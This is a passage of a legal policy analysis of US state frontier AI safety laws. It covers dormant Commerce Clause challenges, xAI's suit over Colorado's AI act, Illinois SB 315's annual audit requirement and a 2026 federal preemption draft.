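The order and the FTC's draft both name Colorado's law, but neither names a frontier law. The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, the frontier law that Illinois adopted in July 2026.

The order also did not stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, described states as increasingly regulating AI, including what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Their bills had become narrower. Levy attributes this to governors having vetoed or derailed broader bills as too onerous for the industry, though the threat of lawsuits could also have contributed.

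### The constitutional version of the patchwork argument

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Opponents of state AI laws can use it to answer Wiener's point about inaction in Washington, because a state that lacks the power to regulate something does not gain that power when Congress fails to act.

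Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, three months before the order. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, one of the backers of Leading the Future. They argue that Congress should govern the national market for AI models, while states should police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. They also argue that a state that regulates model development ends up regulating conduct in other states, because developers build a model once for the whole country.

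Their main frontier example is the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025. It applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". A company in Washington State could train a model there, release it for anyone to download and never deal with a New York customer. If another business used the model in New York, the developer might be liable. The company would also have to publish information about safety decisions its staff made in Seattle.

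### The three tests and what the pork case left of them

Courts have drawn three tests from the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses in favour of its own, control commerce wholly outside its borders, or burden interstate commerce too heavily relative to the local benefit.

The last of these comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant across the California border, which would have required building a new plant for about $200,000. Arizona mainly wanted the fruit to carry the state's name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower and held that an even-handed law is invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

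The Court reconsidered the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Since California imports nearly all its pork, the cost of changing the pens fell mostly on farmers in other states, who challenged the law and lost.

The ban on discrimination survived untouched, and the farmers did not claim that California had favoured its own producers.

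The test of extraterritorial reach is now much weaker. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect conduct elsewhere, since many ordinary state laws do that. In a footnote, the Court kept a narrower objection to laws that directly regulate "out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". Some lower courts still apply that objection. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states.

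The justices also left *Pike* in place, though they disagreed about how to use it. Four found the burden on farmers insufficient. Five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, believed judges had no way to weigh it against the moral benefit of treating pigs better. The other four dissented and would have sent the case back to a lower court to weigh the two. Perault and Ramaswamy are therefore not quite right when they write that a majority found the burden insufficient and that the four dissenters would have invalidated the law.

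So *Ross* is a little better for opponents of state AI laws than Perault and Ramaswamy suggest, because most of the Court took the cost to out-of-state producers seriously. But a challenger still has to persuade judges to compare very different things, which Barrett and two other justices in the majority said courts cannot do.

### Applying the tests to a frontier disclosure law

A law that requires every large frontier developer selling in the state to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, wherever the developer is based, passes the discrimination test fairly easily because it treats local and outside companies alike. California's law is especially hard to call protectionist, because xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. New York's law mostly binds companies based elsewhere, but that is not discrimination if a New York company of the same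 size would have the same duties.

A disclosure law has less extraterritorial reach than California's pork rule, which dictated how farmers in other states kept their animals if they wanted to sell in California. A disclosure law requires a company to describe how it trains and tests its models and to follow that description, but the company chooses the methods. A developer with paying customers in the state also has an obvious connection to that state.

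The Washington State company in Perault and Ramaswamy's example is a harder case, because the footnote in *Ross* might protect it if it had no business in New York. But a company with over $500 million in annual revenue and no New York customers would be unusual. A foreign developer of open models is perhaps the most plausible example, and New York would struggle to enforce a penalty against it.

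Perault and Ramaswamy's better argument is that AI companies have fewer choices than the farmers in *Ross* had. A farmer could change the whole farm, set aside some pigs for California, or stop selling there. They point out that an AI developer can't publish a framework that covers only New York's share of its risk, and that a developer of open models can't keep them out of one state. They add that companies offering free chatbots can't recover their costs by raising prices.

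Critics made similar arguments against state internet laws. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes replied in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001) that these critics had misread the doctrine, because states routinely and lawfully regulate activities that impose costs elsewhere. Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh later argued in *State Regulation of Online Behavior* (2023) that online companies can now identify a user's location cheaply enough to apply different rules in different states. That approach works for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download. It also helps little with a safety framework, which covers the model as a whole.

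A duty that a company can't divide by state may still cost little. Once a developer has published its framework for California, New Yorkers can read it too, at no extra cost to the developer. The inability to divide compliance by state matters much more when a law changes the product, as with the ban on unreasonably risky models in the June version of the RAISE Act. If New York had blocked an open release under that ban, which Hochul's amendments removed, people in all fifty states would have gone without the model.

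Under the *Pike* balancing test, the burden on a large developer seems modest. Anthropic told California that SB 53 would formalise what it and several rivals already did. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that paperwork may not be significant for companies with hundreds of lawyers, and focus on start-ups. They cite a study that found Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. That finding is relevant to laws that cover small companies, but the main duties in California's and New York's laws, like those in the June version of the RAISE Act, fall only on large developers.

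The benefits are harder to establish. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that procedures do not make models safer, and claim that the RAISE Act did not contain "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use". Yet they also object that the act required safeguards against critical harm and could have barred a release, so they count these provisions as burdens but not as benefits.

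Their doubt about paperwork is more reasonable for the amended law, which relies on disclosure. Nobody has measured whether published frameworks prevent catastrophes, and doing so would be difficult. The free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A judge would not have to settle this question, because a law fails the *Pike* test only if its burden is *clearly* excessive. Even a small chance of preventing a mass-casualty attack in the state would be hard to dismiss when the burden is modest and falls on a few rich companies.

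Another line of cases comes closer to the ordinary patchwork argument. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A truck could not legally drive through both states without stopping to change its mudguards. The case shows that courts can already deal with the worst kind of patchwork, in which a company cannot comply with two states' laws at once. California's and New York's frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

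Disclosure laws also face a First Amendment objection, that the state is forcing companies to speak. xAI has raised this objection to a California law on training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a district court refused to block the law and that xAI appealed. A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, and it would apply equally to a disclosure law passed by Congress.

### The suit over Colorado's AI law

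The Commerce Clause argument has reached court in a case about Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and medical care. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination, and to disclose the risks of such discrimination to the businesses using their systems, the public and the attorney general.

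xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company made two claims under the Commerce Clause. One was that the law regulated business wholly outside Colorado, because it protected residents wherever they were. If a Colorado resident visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok in a medical decision, xAI could be liable, even though neither company was based in Colorado.

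The other was a *Pike* claim. xAI said it would have to alter its products nationwide, and perhaps retrain Grok, for a speculative benefit, since existing laws already prohibit discrimination and the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were causing it. To show the size of the burden, xAI quoted the sentence about fifty regulatory regimes from Trump's order. The order contains no figures on compliance costs, so the quotation adds little evidence. xAI also argued that the law violated free speech, was too vague, and denied equal protection by permitting discrimination intended to increase diversity.

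The United States joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the Justice Department's first intervention in a case about state AI regulation. Its announcement (Justice Department, 2026) describes an equal protection claim and does not mention the Commerce Clause, although the order had directed the task force to consider commerce claims. The government had a procedural reason to focus on equal protection, because a civil rights statute gives it an automatic right to join equal protection cases of general public importance, and the judge let it in on that basis.

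The court has not yet ruled for either side. On 27 April it approved an agreement to pause the case, as the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows. Weiser may not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in that legislative session, over conduct that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after the ruling. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

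Colorado then repealed the law that xAI was challenging. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that a replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The suit may have added pressure, but Governor Polis and Weiser had been asking for changes since 2024.

The rules for the new law were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to align the rules more closely with federal and other states' requirements. By mid-November the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling. If xAI continues its lawsuit, it will probably have to rewrite its complaint to fit the new law.

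### What the Colorado case implies for frontier laws

Even if the government wins the case it announced in April, a decision based on equal protection would have almost no bearing on frontier laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which don't ask developers to treat people differently by race or sex.

A decision on the Commerce Clause would be more relevant, but Colorado's old law differs from the frontier laws in the respects that xAI emphasises. Colorado's law applied to its residents even when they were in other states, whereas the main frontier duties depend on the size of the developer and the computing power used to train its model. A developer can publish a framework without retraining its model. Existing discrimination laws also prohibited much of what Colorado's law targeted, while no federal law requires frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risk.

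One of xAI's points does apply to the New York and Illinois frontier laws. The company stressed that none of the main AI developers is based in Colorado, and none is based in those two states either. If a court held that a state may not regulate the development of models built elsewhere, even by companies that sell them in the state, both laws would be at risk. California's law would be much safer because the biggest developers it covers are based there. Such a ruling would go well beyond *Ross*, and a decision by the Colorado district court would not bind judges in other states.

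## Illinois's SB 315 and the spread of audit requirements

While xAI's suit against Colorado was on hold, Illinois became the third state to adopt a frontier AI law. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by a large majority in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of the act repeats California's and New York's laws, but from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does.

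Illinois's audit requirement is the best evidence for the claim that state frontier AI laws will diverge, because California and New York had both considered audits and dropped them.

### What Illinois copied

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the other two laws. It defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words, so it also doesn't cover an intrusion like the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody. Developers must produce the same transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and their frameworks must cover the same ten topics.

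DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter version where California and New York differ. They adopted California's whistleblower protections and New York's registration requirement, fees, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They also made small changes of their own, requiring developers to renew their registration every year instead of every two and to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable.

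As enacted, SB 315 requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Some accounts give the deadline as 15 days, which is California's. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Illinois also copied the other states' 24-hour rule for incidents that put lives at imminent risk.

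Like California, Illinois bars its cities from regulating in this area. Section 35 makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a ban on local regulation of AI, but the section covers only frontier models, so Chicago could still regulate hiring software, for example. Illinois did not copy California's exemption for federal contracts, so a developer whose defence contract forbade it to report an incident would face the same conflict in Illinois as in New York.

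Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later. Delaying the framework requirement helps developers little, since California already requires them to publish one.

Because Illinois so often took the stricter option, a developer that follows its rules will also meet most of the other two states' rules. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have created a "de facto national compliance standard", but warns developers to plan for the remaining differences. If each new state copies the template and adds something, the laws will get stricter without becoming much harder to reconcile. That would be closer to R Street's "California effect" than to a patchwork.

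### The annual audit

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the act. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, release transparency reports, summarise internal-use risks for the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

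Some law firms describe the audit more broadly than the Act does. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the developer's compliance with "the Act's obligations", though incident reporting, registration and whistleblower protection are in other sections. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". The Act does not require an auditor to test a model or decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

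The auditor must check what the company did, because section 10 requires a developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises to test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor should check that the tests took place. But the developer writes the framework, and one that promises little is easy to follow. In *Show Your Work*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the resulting accountability "real, if modest" and urges other states to set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

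Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These rules leave out some common safeguards. The developer chooses its own auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Illinois does not license auditors or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. It also sets no waiting period before someone who worked on a developer's safety programme can audit that developer.

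The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may protect these materials by requiring the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, or by restricting note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for sensitive documents, such as those about how a model could help someone make a pathogen. If a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would struggle to document its conclusions.

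The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority;
- the people who worked on the audit and how the auditor handles conflicts of interest;
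- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

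DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general that right. The Illinois legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway, perhaps through investigations or lawsuits, because it exempted any they hold from public records requests. But a developer that receives an unflattering report decides, at least initially, how much of it the state sees.

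The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI auditors are still developing theirs. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the field has roughly a year and a half between the bill's passage and the first audits to build the expertise it needs.

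Akerman, another law firm, observes that the act relies on private third parties' expertise instead of the state's own. Hiring private auditors partly answers one of the better arguments for federal control, that states lack the expertise to supervise frontier developers, though Illinois officials will still need to know enough to recognise a poor audit.

The audit requirement is a clear case of divergence because it adds an expense that California and New York don't impose. But it doesn't conflict with either state's law, and much of the work should be relevant to all three states. An Illinois auditor will check, among other things, whether a developer follows its framework, which will probably be the same in each state.

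That overlap also exposes the developer to more enforcement. If an auditor finds that a company ignored part of its framework, and the finding isn't redacted, the attorneys general of California and New York can read it too. Breaking the framework also violates those states' laws, so one Illinois audit could provide evidence for penalties in three states.

### When a federal standard can replace the Illinois rules

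Section 17 of the Illinois act also has a deference provision, and law firms have stressed different parts of it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* presents it as a way to satisfy the act's incident reporting, risk mitigation and audit requirements through a federal standard. On that reading, it is much broader than California's provision, which covers only incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as similar to the other states' provisions but with an extra condition that the federal standard must also require audits, which makes it sound harder to use.

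The statute supports both descriptions, because the provision is broad in its effect and demanding in its conditions. A developer that declares it will follow a designated federal standard counts as complying with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the standard. In California, the equivalent words refer only to the incident-reporting section. But the Illinois agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it does all of the following:

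1. It sets incident-reporting standards substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter. It does not have to send any reports to Illinois.
2. It aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.
3. It requires large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, under rules at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

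Suppose CAISI issued guidance asking developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with definitions matching the states' own. California could accept it, and New York could too if developers sent the state a copy of each report. Illinois could not, because the guidance would not require audits. Developers would still have to report to Illinois separately, even though the federal reporting standard was as strict as the state's.

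Adding audits to the guidance might not be enough, because the audit condition can be met only by a document that "requires" audits, while the incident-reporting condition can be met by one that only "states" standards. Voluntary guidance doesn't require anything, so the agency would probably need a binding federal law or regulation. Even a federal law that copied Illinois's audit rule word for word might fall short, because the audit condition also covers incident reporting, which Illinois's audit mostly leaves out.

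SB 315 requires the Illinois agency to designate a federal standard once it meets these conditions, while California's law lets the equivalent agency decide whether to do so. This difference has no effect for now because no federal standard qualifies, though a draft federal bill would require audits.

Section 17 does not make clear how many of the act's requirements a developer could skip by meeting a federal standard. Morrison Foerster reads it as excusing only the "corresponding" requirements, so a federal law without whistleblower rules would leave Illinois's whistleblower rules in force. The word "corresponding" does not appear in the statute, and a developer could argue that meeting the whole federal standard satisfies the whole act. Morrison Foerster's reading seems better, because the statute's phrase "to the extent" suggests that federal compliance can satisfy part of the act without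 satisfying all of it, and the legislature probably did not intend a federal rule about incidents and audits to cancel protections for employees.

Illinois would thus accept a federal replacement for more of its law than California would, but only if the replacement included Illinois's most unusual requirement. This fits the California working group's advice that federal action should offer comparable protection. Until a federal replacement takes effect, however, the provision does nothing about duplicate incident reports, the problem California's version was meant to solve.

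### What the companies said

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, although they had disagreed about an earlier Illinois bill. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for a catastrophe unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed that bill, which required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it.

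Both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield and took part in the negotiations that produced SB 315. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, started with a stricter bill that also required plans to protect children from chatbot harms. Anthropic supported the House version of that bill. Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 after what she called "recommendations and red lines" emerged in the talks.

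Moore also reports that, according to people in the statehouse, the industry preferred matching state laws to a patchwork, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic preferred a single federal law to either. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that without federal action, laws like Illinois's were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". In a statement quoted by IAPP, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that "enforceable accountability matters more than ever".

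A trade organisation representing other AI companies opposed the bill, according to a Broadband Breakfast report reposted on longform.social. Google, xAI and Meta did not respond to requests for comment. The support of two leading developers makes it harder to claim that the audit requirement is unworkable, since both will have to comply with it, but it doesn't show that the whole industry accepted audits.

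Anthropic had taken much the same position on SB 53, but OpenAI had changed its mind. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a European code or a federal agreement as a substitute for state rules. A week after Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane (2026) praised all three state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He called them "reverse federalism", in which states build a national standard by "passing laws that mirror one another", and listed independent audits among the core elements that every state should adopt.

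Lehane still warned of "policy creep and a patchwork of state laws". His new patchwork argument is more reasonable than the old one because he no longer asks states to wait for Congress, but he gives no neutral way to tell a useful addition from a harmful one. He wrote that the audit rule "complemented" the other laws, although it was the biggest departure yet from the common template. Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California for a monitoring duty that no state had. OpenAI wants uniformity except for the additions it likes, so its argument is mostly about the content of the rules.

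He also worried that differing laws would divert start-ups' resources, though the main duties in these three laws don't apply to start-ups. His other concern was that states might take on technical reviews better left to federal experts. Illinois largely avoids this by having private auditors do the reviews.

The politicians behind SB 315 agreed with the companies that a federal law would be better. Daniel Didech, a Democratic state representative who worked on the legislation, called a federal approach the "best way" to regulate catastrophic risks, but said states "have had no choice but to step in". At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. Wiener had made the same argument for SB 1047 two years earlier. OpenAI opposed him then but had largely accepted the argument by 2026.

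### Whether other states are adopting audits

So far no state has followed Illinois in requiring audits of frontier developers. Several have passed or considered related measures:

| Measure | Status | Would it make frontier developers undergo audits? | Could an Illinois audit also serve there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No, the scheme is voluntary | There is no audit duty to satisfy |
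| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No, it regulates auditors | Probably, if the auditor meets California's rules |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted | No, it orders a study | There is no audit duty to satisfy |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | In committee in March 2026 | Yes | Partly, because the definitions differ |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Not enacted | Not unless it becomes law | It would depend on the final text |

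Newsom signed the two California bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for approving "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the approval criteria by 1 January 2028, covering matters such as technical skill and conflicts of interest. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require any developer to hire such an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

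Developers that expect lawsuits might still hire these auditors to show that they were careful. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model.

SB 813 could also fill a gap in the Illinois law, which requires competent auditors but has no system for approving them. California will approve auditors, although it doesn't require anyone to hire them. Its criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit requirement begins. A developer could hire a California-approved auditor for its Illinois audit and cite the approval as evidence of competence, but Illinois officials would not have to accept it. SB 813 also directs the California agency to reduce duplication where practicable, including by accepting audits prepared for similar requirements if they meet California's.

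From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls that an AI system needs "for compliance with state law". The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association, opposed an earlier version of the bill.

AB 1405 might cover an audit that Illinois requires of a company based in San Francisco. The auditor would be checking compliance with an Illinois statute, but would largely examine the same controls the company needs to comply with SB 53. But AB 1405 does not affect audits required by "any other statute" that becomes operative before AB 1405 takes effect. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028, a year before California's registry opens, so the exemption may apply if it includes other states' statutes and if AB 1405 is considered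 to take effect when the registry opens.

If both laws apply, an auditor could satisfy them with one audit and one report by following the stricter rule wherever they differ. California's independence rules are stricter in places. They bar an auditor from reviewing its own work and from assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role in the subject of the audit as an employee of the developer. California also requires a description of the audit's limitations, which Illinois does not expressly require.

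The record-keeping rules could cause more trouble. California requires auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for ten years, while Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or keeping materials. A developer that fully used this power could leave its auditor unable to comply with California law. But Illinois doesn't require this restriction, so the developer can avoid the problem by agreeing in its contract to let the auditor keep what California requires. This is about as close as the states' frontier rules have come to conflicting.

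Virginia has only commissioned a study. Under a law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission is to evaluate a framework for independent verification organisations. BillTrack50 lists the commission's report as due by 1 November 2026.

Michigan's bill would go furthest. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025, and LegiList still listed it in committee the following March. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety protocols and to have a third-party auditor confirm that they do. The Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025) makes clear that the bill would cover only developers that meet two tests, spending over $100 million a year on foundation models and $5 million on one model, although MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* presents these as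 alternatives. The bill would therefore not cover a small company merely because it built one $5 million model.

Much of an Illinois audit would be useful in Michigan, since both states would have the auditor compare a company's conduct with its published promises. But Michigan's bill concerns harms with more than 100 casualties, while Illinois's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both also include harms with $1 billion in damage. Michigan's bill selects developers by spending, so it could cover a company with too little revenue to need an Illinois audit. A developer under both laws could probably hire one auditor for a single investigation, but the auditor would have to certify compliance with each law separately.

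## The federal bills of 2026 that would replace state frontier laws

Opponents of state frontier laws had argued since 2024 that Congress should make the rules, but they seldom explained what the rules should be. In the summer of 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed some in a discussion draft in June and a bill in July. Both would, in most respects, require more of the largest developers than the states do. In return, they would stop the states from imposing most of their own frontier duties.

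In March, the White House had issued the legislative recommendations that Trump's December order called for. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating AI development, which it treated as an interstate matter that affects national security. Perault and Ramaswamy had drawn much the same line between developing models and using them. The White House also advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. It left Congress to decide what duties frontier developers would have once the state duties were gone.

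Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted Congress to carry out the White House's plan through several bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trump had recently signed another executive order that, by The Daily Signal's account, asked some companies to let the government review their frontier models for 30 days before release. Many of the draft act's own requirements would have been binding.

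### What the June draft would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) puts its frontier rules first, though most of its 269 pages concern jobs, cybersecurity and research. It takes the basic structure of those rules from California, including the computing threshold for a frontier model and the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, and other frontier developers would have lighter duties. Developers with revenue of $50 million or less would have no frontier duties, whereas the state laws set no minimum revenue for transparency and incident reports.

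Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days of discovering them, or tell the police within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. The deadline is the same as California's, but the list of incidents is much broader. It includes any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the following month's Hugging Face attack, which the state laws may not cover.

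The list also includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Taken literally, this could require a report every time a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring a safeguard, and CAISI would struggle to find the serious incidents among all the reports. Obernolte and Trahan dropped this category in July.

For models that a company uses only internally, the draft is weaker than the state laws. It requires CAISI to set up a confidential channel for reports on the risks of internal use, but sets no schedule for sending them. The states require a summary every three months.

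States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay a state's case by filing its own suit and pursuing it slowly.

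### Federally licensed auditors

Under the June draft, each large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by CAISI, to examine it every six months. The organisation would check whether the developer had done what it promised, as an Illinois auditor does, and would also judge whether the promises were good enough.

These auditors would need a standard, which no state law provides. The draft calls for risk mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh" its catastrophic risk. This test is ambitious and vague. An auditor would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent auditors could easily disagree. The test would also allow a model to be more dangerous if it were more useful.

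Failing the test would not by itself bring a fine. The penalty clause covers developers that don't hire an auditor, deny it access, skip the follow-up report, fail to keep records or misrepresent the findings. It does not mention developers that keep running a model after the auditor finds its safeguards inadequate, although CAISI could write rules on when a developer must take corrective action.

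The draft would let CAISI see the unredacted audit report on request, a right that Illinois does not expressly give state officials. The public would see less than in Illinois, where developers must publish a redacted copy. The draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests and has CAISI publish only industry-wide summaries of its findings.

The draft also protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Perhaps few firms would take the work without some protection, because a lawsuit over one missed danger could bankrupt them. But this protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a careless audit.

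### What the June draft would preempt

Section 121 would bar any state or local law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" such a law, so the ban would cover existing laws too. It would apply to all AI models, so it might also override California's law on training data, which xAI is challenging in court.

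DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". The draft preserves state laws on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment. It also preserves generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, so California's suit against OpenAI could continue.

The line between development and deployment is easy to apply to a law on hiring software, which concerns how employers use a finished product, but hard to apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which cover a model from training through release and beyond. So DLA Piper seems right to say only that the draft "could" preempt those three laws.

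States would most clearly lose their requirements for the parts of a framework that cover testing and safeguards before release, and Illinois would lose its audit of those parts. A state could no longer require developers to report incidents during training, though it could probably still require reports of incidents after release. A loss of control might therefore be reportable in California only if it happened after release.

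Transparency reports are harder to classify. A developer must publish one when it releases a model, which is arguably an activity "upon" deployment, but much of the report describes tests the developer ran before release.

In most of the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but section 121 requires only that the model be available for use, copying or combination with other software. California could therefore argue that a model running inside a laboratory is already deployed under section 121, and that the state can still ask for summaries of internal use. New York and Illinois could similarly argue that they may still make developers register before deploying or operating a model, even if they can no longer require registration before developing one.

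California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules might survive as employment law, or they might be preempted because they apply specifically to frontier developers. The draft's own whistleblower section protects people who report violations of federal law. SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger when no law has been broken, a protection they would lose if its whistleblower rules were preempted.

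Obernolte and Trahan could have avoided most of these disputes by listing the state duties they meant to displace, as they did in July. As drafted, section 121 might have left three similar state laws only partly enforceable and led to years of litigation over which parts remained.

### When the three years end

The preemption would expire three years after the law passed, unless Congress renewed it. The section giving CAISI its powers would expire on the same day, as would the framework, reporting and audit duties, although those duties and the preemption would not take effect at the same time.

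If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, states would have had to stop enforcing their development rules that day. CAISI would have had until the end of June to open its channel for incident reports, and developers until January 2028 to publish their first federal frameworks and hire auditors. For up to a year, no government could have required a developer to follow a framework for training and testing its models. The federal framework duty would then have lasted two years, until January 2030.

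The state laws would probably come back into force in 2030 without new votes, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but doesn't repeal it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a state insolvency law could operate again once Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy law that had displaced it. A law that a state passed during the three years would be less certain to take effect, because the draft forbids states even to "establish" one.

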